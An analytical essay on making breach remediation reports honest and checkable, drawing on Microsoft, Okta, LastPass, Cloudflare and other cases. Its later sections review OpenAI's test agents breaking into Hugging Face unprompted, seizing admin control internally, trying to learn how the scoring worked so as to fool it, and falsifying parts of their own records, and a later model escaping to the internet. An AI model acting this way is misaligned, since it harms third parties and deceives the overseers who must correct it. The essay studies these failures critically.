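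The Board disagreed, and it had the better argument. If nobody knows how the key got out, customers can't tell whether thieves could take the next one the same way. The September notice lists several faults on the crash-dump route as corrected, but the thieves may never have used that route. Lawfare argued that the crash-dump explanation should have dropped from "most probable" to "theoretically possible".

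Microsoft's internal investigation would have made a more informative report. The company had drawn up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including far-fetched ones such as a quantum computer that could break the encryption. For each hypothesis, a team tried to prove how the theft had occurred, that it could no longer occur in that way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. A company that doesn't know the cause can still report how many routes it has considered and how many it has closed.

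Okta got the scope of its breach wrong. On 20 October, KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reported Okta's statement that a "very small number" of customers were affected. On 3 November, Okta said it had "finalized" its investigation and put the number at 134, less than 1% of its customers. On 29 November, it announced that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of everyone who used the affected support system. This excluded only customers on separate support systems, such as those in two high-security environments.

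Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023) explains how the company found the error. Its staff recreated the reports that the intruder had run and noticed that one file in the logs was larger than their own copy. The intruder had removed the filters from that report before downloading it on 28 September, the first day of the intrusion, so the clue had been in the logs throughout. Names and email addresses are less dangerous than the session tokens in some of the 134 customers' files, which let the intruder take over the logins of five of those customers. But many of the people on the list were administrators, who are especially attractive targets for phishing. Okta deserves some credit for checking its work after declaring it finished, and for explaining the mistake. The figure of 134 was still right for the customers whose files the intruder had opened, but Okta had been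 wrong to call its work "finalized".

LastPass, which stores people's passwords in encrypted vaults, escalated its account over four months. Toubba (2022), in *Notice of Security Incident*, keeps all four versions on one page:

- 25 August: an intruder took source code, and the company has seen no evidence of access to customer data or vaults.
- 15 September: the investigation is complete, the intruder was active for four days in August, and there is still no evidence of access to customer data.
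- 30 November: someone has reached "certain elements" of customers' information.
- 22 December: the intruder copied names, billing addresses, telephone numbers and a backup of customers' vaults, in which the passwords were encrypted but the website addresses were not.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later fined the company £1,228,283. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), the intruder copied the backups between 19 August and 22 September 2022. LastPass therefore gave both of its "no evidence" assurances during that period.

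The assurances were true if read narrowly. They covered only "this incident", the break-in to a development environment that held no customer data, and LastPass counts the theft of the backups as a second incident. But the intruder had taken an encrypted key to the backups in the first incident. LastPass thought the key was safe because only four senior engineers stored the means to decrypt it. On 12 August, the day the company opened its formal investigation, an intruder was already inside the home computer of one of the four. The scope of a breach has to include everything the stolen material gives access to, even if investigators count the use of that material as a separate incident.

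LastPass also never established the full extent of the first incident, according to the ICO, because the intruder had covered his tracks and a scheduled upgrade of the laptop's operating system coincided with the break-in. In its September notice, LastPass admitted that the method of the initial compromise was "inconclusive", yet gave a firm four-day limit for the activity. Monitoring failed too. An automatic alert on 15 October went to a mailing list where all but one member worked for a sister company, and LastPass's security team heard about it 18 days later. The company conceded in a report, cited by ITBusiness.ca's *Senior LastPass developer’s home computer hacked*, that alerting and logging had been on but had not immediately revealed anything unusual.

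LastPass gave some customers advice that turned out to be wrong. In December 2022 it told businesses using its federated login, in which the employer's own system unlocks the vault, that the intruder had no access to the fragments of their hidden master passwords and that they did not need to do anything. On 1 March 2023, 69 days later, Toubba (2023), in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions*, listed one of those fragments among the stolen data. *LastPass breach update* (2023), a critical commentary, pointed out that these businesses were affected after all and that attackers might be able to decrypt their data without guessing any passwords.

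A company and its regulator can also differ widely on the cause of a breach. In the March notice, Toubba stressed that no defect in a LastPass product had caused the breach, and that the intruder had exploited vulnerable third-party software on an engineer's computer. The software was Plex, a home media server. The ICO focused more on why LastPass let senior staff open their work vaults from personal computers and link their private and work accounts so that one master password opened both.

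### Labels, corrections and the case for waiting

These cases suggest that remediation reports should label each finding confirmed, probable or unknown, and keep dated corrections where readers of the original will see them. The labels need definitions, or a lab could call everything probable. A finding is confirmed if records directly show it. It is probable if the evidence favours it over alternatives that the lab names. Otherwise it is unknown, even if it sounds plausible.

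In the invented breach, the lab can confirm that the thief used the grader's login for 60 days. The password is in the list stolen from the hobby website, so he probably got it there, though he might have bought it elsewhere. The lab doesn't know whether he opened the safeguard documents in the first 30 days, and it won't be able to find out.

Under these definitions, Microsoft would have had to label its crash dump explanation unknown in September 2023, because it had found no dump containing the key. LastPass could not have labelled its four-day limit confirmed. Okta is a harder case because its investigators believed their figure of 134 and would have labelled it confirmed in good faith. Labels don't prevent honest mistakes, so the rule also needs to require visible corrections.

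Microsoft's correction was late but in some respects well made. It is dated, appears above the original text, and separates what has changed from what has not. However, the original text still includes the incorrect statements that the investigation found the dump and has concluded. Neither is marked as wrong, so anyone who skips to the explanation will read the error. A note beside each withdrawn sentence would prevent this. LastPass's stack of notices has a similar merit because, although it embarrasses the company, it lets customers see what they were relying on in September.

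The main objection to this is that early explanations are often wrong, so a lab should wait until it knows what happened. The Microsoft case supports this objection. Based on Microsoft's initial advice, investigators at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suspected that the hackers were stealing login tokens from victims' devices, especially iPhones and iPads. They spent their first two days collecting as many devices as possible, but the theory was wrong, and they could have spent that time on other work.

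Microsoft waited nearly three months before publishing the crash-dump story, and the story was still wrong. Microsoft's mistake was to present a hypothesis as a finding, which a company can do however long it waits. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft also delayed contacting CISA, the US cyber defence agency, because it was reluctant to share data until it was more certain of the cause. Outsiders may hold the missing evidence, as BeyondTrust did for Okta, but they can offer it only if they know what the company is looking for.

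Much of what people need to know does not depend on the cause. Microsoft cancelled the stolen key in June 2023 without knowing how the thieves had got it, and could tell customers that it had done so and what the key would have opened. A lab in the same position can reasonably hold back an untested theory, but it should still publish the scope it has established, mark the cause as unknown, and give a date for the next update.

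## Credential and access fixes: how a report shows that the breach is closed

A lab can start repairs before it knows the cause, as Microsoft did when it cancelled its stolen key. The remediation report has to convince people who will never see the repaired systems, so its statements should be specific enough to disprove if they are false. "We have rotated all affected credentials" is hard to contradict, because the lab decides which credentials count as affected. If the invented lab from the previous section writes "we cancelled all 300 graders' logins on 1 May", any grader whose old login still works on 2 May can show that the statement is false.

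### Finding and cancelling the credentials

The lab first needs a list of every credential the intruder could have seen, which is usually longer than the list of credentials used in the breach. Credentials can be in unexpected places. After a breach at another supplier, Drift, Cloudflare told customers to treat anything they had typed into a support request as compromised, because people paste keys there when they ask for help.

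Deleting a secret from code also does not cancel it. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes a test in which the company GitGuardian hid nine credentials in a simulated code repository and pointed an AI agent at it. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine, including a key that had been removed in the next revision of the code. GitGuardian's business is finding leaked secrets, so it benefits from alarming results. The finding is still plausible, because code repositories are designed to keep old versions. The evidence to look for in a report is a count of credentials by type and a list of the places the lab searched.

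Next, the lab has to end live sessions. When someone logs in, the system typically gives their browser a token that stands in for the password until the session ends. Changing the password may leave that token working, so an intruder who is already logged in can carry on. The report should state when the lab ended all sessions and when the intruder was last active. A delay of hours matters because an intruder can start taking data within minutes. In a case that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, and that Help Net Security also described, an AI agent found a leaked secret on the code-sharing site GitHub and was taking data from the victim's key store five minutes after it began searching.

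Then the lab issues new keys. It can replace its own, but customers have to install theirs, and some will delay. Chainstack, a blockchain infrastructure company, faced this problem after a breach in October 2026. The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026) reports that the company treated customers' node credentials as exposed and asked customers to replace them, which they could do without downtime. Chainstack could truthfully call the incident contained while some of those credentials still worked. A report on such a breach should include how many old keys still work and when the company will disable them.

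In July 2026, Hugging Face wrote that it had replaced the affected credentials and had begun a wider, precautionary replacement of others. It was open about the second replacement being unfinished, and it needs to follow up with the date that work ended.

### The four credentials Cloudflare missed

Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, learned that an almost complete rotation of credentials can leave a breach open. On 18 October 2023 it discovered an attack on its systems that used a token stolen in the breach at Okta. Two days later Cloudflare (2023) announced that no customer information or systems had been affected, "because of our rapid response".

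Cloudflare's *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (2024), by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, explains that the company meant to replace all of the thousands of credentials leaked through Okta but missed four. One was a token that gave an outside service access to Cloudflare's internal tools. The other three were service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people. Staff had not replaced the four because they believed nobody used them.

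An intruder began probing with these credentials on 14 November and got into Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker the next day, four weeks after the company had discovered the first attack. He opened only 202 of 194,100 wiki pages and 36 of about 2 million bug tickets, but he chose what to read, including tickets on replacing secrets and on the response to the Okta breach. He also viewed 120 of 11,904 code repositories and packed up 76 of them. Cloudflare couldn't confirm whether he had taken those 76, so it assumed that he had and replaced the secrets in them.

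A single response time can mislead readers about whether a breach is closed. An automatic alert reached Cloudflare's security team at 16:00 on 23 November, two minutes after the intruder gave one of the service accounts administrator rights. The team disabled that account 35 minutes later. After another 48 minutes, it disabled a second account, which the intruder had created to look like an ordinary employee's. But the intruder had also installed remote-control software on the server. The last known intruder activity came at 10:44 the next morning, nearly 19 hours after the alert, and Cloudflare removed the software at 11:59. A report that said only that the team disabled the account within 35 minutes would have been accurate, but readers would have taken it to mean that the intruder no longer had access.

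Cloudflare then replaced all of its production credentials, more than 5,000 in total. It ran forensic checks on 4,893 systems and reinstalled and restarted every machine in its global network. The intruder had tried and failed to access a data centre in São Paulo that was not yet in use. Cloudflare sent that data centre's equipment back to the manufacturers. They found nothing, but Cloudflare replaced the equipment anyway. The emergency project ended on 5 January 2024, and Cloudflare published its account on 1 February, 70 days after detecting the breach.

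These figures make the account unusually easy to assess, but they don't show who checked that 5,000 was the full number. CrowdStrike, an outside security firm, examined the intruder's activity and found nothing that Cloudflare had missed. Prince and colleagues do not say that CrowdStrike audited the list of credentials, and the failure in October was an incomplete list.

Arithmetic is against anyone who works from a list. Suppose a company has 5,000 credentials to replace and a 99.9% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that it catches them all is

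0.999^5000 ≈ 0.7%

Missed credentials tend to cluster, as Cloudflare's did around accounts that looked dormant, so the true chance is probably better than that. Still, a company that reports "99.9% complete" tells its customers very little, because they need to know how many credentials remain and what they give access to.

A company can depend less on the list by cancelling any credential it thinks is unused. Cancelling an unused credential harms nobody, and if the company is wrong, the owner will complain and get a new one. Cloudflare's staff instead left four credentials active because they thought the credentials were unused. A company can also search each system that issues credentials for any that date from before the breach and still work. It should find none, and the report can include that result.

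### Who may use which model

Replacing a credential does not help much if the new one grants as much access as the old one did. The lab should remove accounts that are no longer needed, such as the login of the invented lab's former grader, and replace shared accounts with individual ones. When six people use one login, the lab can't tell from its records which of them did what, and removing one person's access means changing the password for the other five.

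A default password is about the worst kind of shared credential, since anyone can look it up. An intruder got into Chainstack through a monitoring tool that the company had set up for testing and left open to the internet with its default administrator password. He entered on 26 October, reached parts of the production systems on 29 October, and lost access on 31 October, when the company detected him. For old and shared accounts, the evidence of a fix is the number removed and the date the lab last compared its logins with the vendor's list of current staff, both of which the vendor can confirm.

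The Mythos Preview group guessed the model's address, which calls for a different repair. The server that runs the model should check, at every request, whether the account has permission to use that model, so that knowing the address isn't enough to get in. Moving the model to a less predictable address would keep the group out only until somebody learned the new one. An address is hard to keep secret because it appears in logs and software settings, staff have to know it, and the lab can't withdraw it from one person. To show that the permission check works, the lab can send requests to each of its unreleased models from accounts without permission, and publish how many models it tried and how many requests got through.

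Vendors' access also needs limits, because a vendor's own suppliers may be able to use it. Trend Micro, a security company, traces a breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, to malicious software at Context.ai. Intruders used a connection that Vercel trusted to get from Context.ai into Vercel's internal systems, exposing settings from the projects of some customers who had no dealings with Context.ai.

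A vendor that evaluates one model should have access only to that model, only from named accounts, and only until its contract ends. Broad access can help evaluators do better work, and a lab that needs approval for every new model may test less, so it is reasonable to give a few evaluators more access. The lab can still publish how many vendors could reach a restricted model before the breach and how many can now, since those counts give an attacker almost no useful information.

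### Alerts, and a test of the old route

An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and LastPass's went to the wrong mailing list. Hugging Face announced that a serious alert would now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. Outsiders can't check this claim, but the lab can hold unannounced drills and publish the response times, including the slow ones.

Planted links and credentials can reveal a breach without help from the company under suspicion. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the security firm Dragos placed unique web links and fake credentials in about two million prompts and sent them through AI hosting companies. Each fake appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it proved that someone had read that prompt. Attackers used the planted keys for tens of thousands of requests, and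 some of the prompts they read had gone through services that promised not to keep them. A lab could plant similar fakes in its vendors' systems. If nobody uses them, that is weaker evidence that a breach is closed, because a patient intruder may read a key without using it.

Logins and access tokens need their own monitoring, because an intruder with a valid login can look like an ordinary user to tools that monitor only machines and network traffic. In October 2026 the US standards institute NIST published guidance with two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, on incidents involving labs' own AI agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that the guidance's list of things to monitor omits logins and access tokens. Mitiga may hope to sell what he finds missing, and the guidance was not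 written for break-ins by people, but his objection applies to those break-ins too.

As the last step, someone who took no part in the repair should retry the route used in the breach with the old password, an old session token and the old key, and then with another contractor's current login. The test with the current login matters most, because it shows whether the lab repaired the weakness or only shut out one person.

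The tester should also try more than once. The newsletter *EPIC FAILS in Application Development Security practice processes* reports that the security company Aikido found that a deleted Google API key can keep working for a while. Aikido advised security teams to allow 30 minutes, and Google closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". A key that fails at noon may have been working at 11:45, so a report should give the time the key stopped working as the time of cancellation.

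A failed attempt shows that this route is closed. It can't show that there is no other.

### NEAR AI's one-day report

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) came out one day after 8 November 2026, when the intruder could have watched users' requests, compared with 70 days for Cloudflare's report. It does not give the date on which the company detected the intruder. It lists the repairs in roughly the order above. On detection, NEAR AI revoked all active sessions and administrator credentials, replaced all the tokens its agents used, took its old chat product offline, and fixed the software flaw on every server that runs models. It also revoked two customers' API keys, which had appeared in logs. The company reports that it has since replaced all remaining credentials and completed a full forensic review, leaving only any notices that regulators require.

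That list is useful to a customer who needs to know what to do today, but it is weaker evidence than Cloudflare's that the breach is closed. NEAR AI says "all" but gives no number of credentials or completion times, and names no outside reviewer. It also describes its findings as those of the "investigation to date", which is hard to reconcile with a completed review.

NEAR AI's confidential computing system uses protected hardware to hide customers' requests even from the company itself. The company publishes the system's code and configuration so that anyone can verify what is running. This may let an outsider confirm that the company has repaired the flaw, but not that it has replaced passwords.

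NEAR AI's breach was smaller, and no one could reasonably expect Cloudflare to reinstall a global network in a day. But a lab can report both quickly and in detail by publishing the list of repairs within days and adding counts, times and test results as it gets them.

### When the intruder has copied the weights

All these repairs work only if the intruder still needs the lab's systems, and an intruder who has copied the model weights does not. The lab can disable only the copies it holds. After the AI-agent intrusion at Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model involved and closed it to research access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026).

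Changing encryption keys doesn't protect files that were already stolen. If those files were encrypted, the thief can still read them with the old key, so the report should say whether he has that key or could get it later. It should also say which model he took and whether the copy was complete enough to run.

The report should then address who may hold the copy. A gang that wants money may sell it to several buyers, while an intelligence service will probably keep it secret. The lab will often not know which it is dealing with, in which case it can answer "unknown".

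The report also has to list the safeguards that no longer apply to the stolen model. These include the filters that inspect requests, which run on the lab's computers, and the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which the thief can undo with further training. If the lab had told the public that the model was safe because few people could use it, it should explicitly withdraw that claim. If it restricted the model to give defenders time, it should tell them immediately that the time may have run out.

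RAND provides a scale for how well a lab protects its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers a lab could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: the standard operations of the world's most capable state hacking organisations.
- SL5: those organisations' top-priority operations.

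Labs have adopted RAND's security levels. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, used them to recommend how strongly the company should protect models with particular dangerous abilities.

If a lab stated its security level before a breach, readers can check the remediation report against that claim. If the lab claimed SL3 and a criminal gang stole the weights, the claim was probably wrong. If a state stole them, the claim may have been right but the level too low for the model. This gives labs a reason to blame a state, so readers should ask what the theft required as well as who carried it out. Cloudflare believed that its intruder probably worked for a state, and it may well be right, but the intruder got in with four credentials that the company had forgotten to cancel, which a much weaker attacker could also have used.

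Protecting weights can delay training and hurt a lab's business. The delay of more than a month that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus affected pre-training, the long first stage of training, for a new base model. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* also reports the company's warning that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that pre-training of the next model would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This may be the delay in the prospectus or a further one. He also wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to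 improve safety* likewise describes it as proactive. These accounts do not tie either disclosure to the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview.

The length of a delay doesn't show how much protection the lab added in that time. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Readers can't tell from that count how many of the issues were serious or how many remain. They would learn more from knowing how many people can still reach a full copy of the weights, and which RAND level an outside assessor thinks the clusters meet.

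Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for running models on protected hardware of the kind NEAR AI uses, to keep both model weights and customer data confidential. NEAR AI's breach shows that this protection has limits. The intruder exploited a flaw in the software inside the protected environment, and the hardware offered no defence.

### From vague promises to checkable statements

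The table uses the example of the invented lab from earlier, whose vendor had 300 graders. The lab found the thief on 30 April and published its report on 15 June. Specific statements can be false too, but more people can notice when they are than when a vague statement is false.

| Vague promise | Checkable statement | Who could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| We ended the unauthorised access | We closed every session on the grading system at 09:40 on 30 April. The thief's last request came at 09:12 | A reviewer with the access records |
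| We rotated all affected credentials | The thief could have seen 300 graders' logins, 2 shared administrator logins and 12 keys. All 314 had stopped working by 18:00 on 1 May | Any grader with an old login |
| We removed unnecessary accounts | 23 of the 300 logins belonged to people who had left, and we did not replace them. Each administrator now has a personal login | The grading firm |
| We have strengthened access controls | Since 20 May the server has checked each account's permission for each model. 40 graders may use the restricted model, and before the breach all 300 logins opened it | A grader without permission who can open the model |
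| We are working closely with our vendors | Two vendors can reach a restricted model, down from five. Their permission ends with their contracts | The other three vendors |
| We have improved our monitoring | Our staff have received the grading system's alerts since 25 May. They answered two drills within 11 minutes and a third, on a Sunday night, after 74 | Staff who took part in the drills |
| We have verified the fix | On 3 June a team that had not worked on the repair tried the thief's login, an old session and 20 current logins without permission. None opened the restricted model | An outside tester who repeats the attempt |
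| We continue to invest in security | 190 of the 277 current graders now need a second proof of identity. We will block the rest on 15 July if they have not set it up | Any grader who can still log in without one on 16 July |

The drill that took 74 minutes is the entry most likely to persuade a sceptical reader that the lab ran the drills, though a communications department would want to cut it because it is embarrassing.

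The final entry is risky to publish, because thieves could learn from it that 87 logins are still protected only by a password. The lab could reasonably publish the deadline in June and withhold the number until 15 July.

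## Outside review and what may be withheld

Someone outside a lab can discover some security failures, as when a grader notices that his old login still works, but can't count the requests an intruder sent or find out which alarms the staff ignored. Readers depend on the lab for these facts, and the lab writes its report with customers, investors and possible lawsuits in mind. Readers still have some grounds for believing the report if the lab admits things that hurt it, if a victim's separate records support its account, or if a reviewer saw the evidence and was free to contradict the lab.

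### Degrees of independence

"Independent review" can describe a researcher with full access to the logs or a consultant who reads a summary and signs it. Five questions help to tell such arrangements apart:

- Who chose the reviewer? A lab that chooses can avoid anyone it expects to be harsh.
- Who pays? A firm that hopes for more work from the lab has a reason to be kind.
- Who set the scope? A reviewer can give an honest answer to a question that the lab picked because the answer was flattering.
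- What could the reviewer see? Someone who reads the original logs can find things that the lab missed or left out of its summary.
- Who controls publication? If the lab can delete findings, readers learn little from the absence of bad ones.

Whether a lab pays its reviewer probably gets more attention than it deserves. Companies pay their own auditors, and people still rely on the auditors' opinions, largely because professional standards determine what an auditor must examine and the company can't edit the result. An unpaid reviewer who sees only what the lab selects and needs its approval to publish gives readers less assurance.

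### The reports on the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems without anyone at OpenAI telling them to. The reports that followed are the fullest public account so far of a security failure at an AI lab, although the incident did not involve an outsider breaking into a lab.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
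| 13 July | The intrusion ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible, and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 28 or 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a forensic account of 23 pages |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report of 37 pages, and two research organisations publish a review of 91 pages |

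Most of these dates come from the technical report, in which OpenAI places the compromise between 11 and 13 July. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Hugging Face did not yet know which AI model the attacker had used when it made its announcement. The date of the forensic account is slightly uncertain. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives 29 July, but an OpenAI update dated 28 July already links to it.

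OpenAI published its first notice quickly and described it as preliminary. In it, OpenAI (2026) called one of the models involved a "pre-release model". A week later the company added a dated update above the original text, explaining that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The original text still has the old description.

The company was vaguer about what would come next. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about the incident the day before. OpenAI later promised the report "in the coming weeks" and published it 36 days after the first notice. OpenAI could easily have set a date for an interim update, which would have let readers see whether the investigation was on schedule.

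### What OpenAI's report covers

The technical report explains how the intrusion happened and why the agents behaved as they did. It also describes the company's response, sets out a plan of repairs, and ends with a timeline accurate to the minute. Its most persuasive part is the list of warnings that OpenAI missed:

- In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the report, the leaders who handled a related incident in July did not know how significant this was.
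- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test of the agents' hacking ability, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. They took the system offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led it to act sooner. A company that cared only about its reputation would have left out the advice of 27 June, which few outsiders could have discovered. The admission makes the rest of the report more believable, though a company can admit one mistake while hiding a worse one.

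The report gives less detail on management decisions. It states that a warning in May did not reach the people who needed it, but does not explain what about OpenAI's organisation kept it from them. The company writes that it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so a fuller explanation may follow.

Forlini also found that the report omits the prompt, the instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents. OpenAI did not respond when she asked about it. The prompt could help show whether the cause was badly worded instructions or the model's general tendency to break rules, which would be harder to fix. The test came with standard prompts that a lab could use unchanged or adapt, so OpenAI could at least have said in a sentence which it did.

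She also points out that Hugging Face published lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report is almost all text and omits the messages between agents that its staff had shown at a security conference. Her criticism of the report is fair but a little hard on OpenAI, because the summary it published the same day quotes several such messages.

OpenAI's plan of repairs also needs careful reading, because the list under "Changes made" mixes finished work with tools that it "is developing". OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, catching the same incident is an easy test. OpenAI could have asked outside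 reviewers to try the system on incidents that OpenAI had not used to improve it.

### The METR and Redwood Research review

METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep AI systems under control, did the 91-page review at OpenAI's request. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

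OpenAI had planned a two-day visit at the end of July. In their first report, the researchers raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so the company invited them back. In their second, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again and gave them a broader set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, since a lab that wanted only a favourable quotation could have stopped after the first visit.

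Scope limited the review more than access did. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later, so in practice they examined a single week. The scope excluded the warning in May, the agents' later activity in OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation, and its planned repairs. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm it, but because both documents appeared on the same day, a reader could easily assume that they had confirmed it.

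The evidence also had weaknesses that more time might not have fixed. The researchers looked only at agents that had joined the unauthorised communication. They had to rely on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to do much of the reading. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record. A reviewer of an AI-agent intrusion therefore needs log copies that the agents could not have changed.

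OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review except its scope and terms. In return, METR stated at the top that, apart from the removals it marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. The reviewers stand by those conclusions, but they admit that they worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during editing. Anyone who can investigate only when invited will feel the same pressure.

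Even so, the reviewers disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had said in July that the agents wanted the answers to their test. METR concluded that they already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's technical report still describes an attempt to find or steal the solutions, although its summary also discusses the scoring. A lab that accepted only OpenAI's July explanation might hide the answers better and expect the problem to go away.

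METR has since called for independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants to know, among other things, which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were switched on.

### CrowdStrike and the victim's account

OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, the security firm that also examined Cloudflare's breach, to check its main findings and help identify repairs. CrowdStrike knows far more about ordinary intrusions than a handful of AI researchers do, so its agreement would be valuable. But the public reports of 26 August came from OpenAI and from METR and Redwood. Readers got CrowdStrike's view only through OpenAI, so they can't tell how much the firm checked or whether it disagreed with anything. They could have learned both from a signed page by CrowdStrike listing what it examined and what it could not confirm.

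Hugging Face's account is valuable because the company kept its own records and had suffered the harm. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion partly by comparing findings with Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found, and its investigation also turned up the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI would have had difficulty inventing or concealing that match on its own.

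However, a victim is not a neutral party. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account, and by then OpenAI had given Hugging Face access to a programme that offers its models to security teams. Hugging Face also had an obvious interest in showing that it responded well. These facts don't make the account unreliable, but it is most useful as a check on what happened inside Hugging Face, because the company could not see why OpenAI staff had let the tests continue.

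### Later terms for outside assessors

In November, OpenAI signed agreements that let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their access may include unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. A lab could use similar terms for a breach investigation, though that is not the purpose of these agreements.

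The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. That last rule is clever because it lets readers know that OpenAI refused without revealing what the employee said.

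Critics wanted the outside assessors to have more access. Sam Altman had pledged in September to give outsiders the same access as an employee, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was narrow and excluded the company's internal messaging system. According to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, the version of the report carried by Head Topics, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

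The restriction on interviews would be a serious problem in a breach investigation. The person who advised on 27 June against stopping the test may remember a reason that is not recorded in any log. An investigator should be able to interview that person without their employer present.

### Representative Casar's request

Members of Congress also asked for more information. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), a press release from Rep. Greg Casar, reports that he and dozens of colleagues wrote to both companies on 10 August about their recent security lapses. Both replied, and the release links to their letters. Casar concedes that they supplied some information, and he takes OpenAI's letter as evidence of significant security errors, both by the company and in outside software it relied on. But on 2 September he called both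 replies "insufficient" because neither company had released its logs, and he asked for new replies by 15 September.

He writes that Anthropic had also not fully answered most of his questions. He particularly wanted to know how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside the environment it was supposed to stay in, and whether Anthropic had told anyone.

Casar asked for too much in seeking raw logs, but it was reasonable to ask for the number of incidents. Raw logs of a break-in can contain working attack methods, other companies' passwords and people's private data. A lab should show them to an investigator or to cleared congressional staff, but it has good reason not to publish them. The number of incidents contains none of those things, so a company that knows the number should publish it.

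The report would need to define what it counts as an incident. On 16 September, the day after Casar's deadline, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, counts 80. Both numbers could be right if they use different definitions.

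### What happened after the first fixes

KEYT reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mia Glaese, told reporters on 18 August that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent a repeat of the Hugging Face incident. On 20 September, 25 days after the technical report, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

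This event was much smaller than the one in July, but it was a failure of the tighter limits on internet access that OpenAI had listed among its repairs. OpenAI's monitors did detect the model's activity, whereas in July a week passed between the end of the intrusion and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were behind it. The September episode is therefore some evidence that the company had improved its detection of escapes more than its prevention of them.

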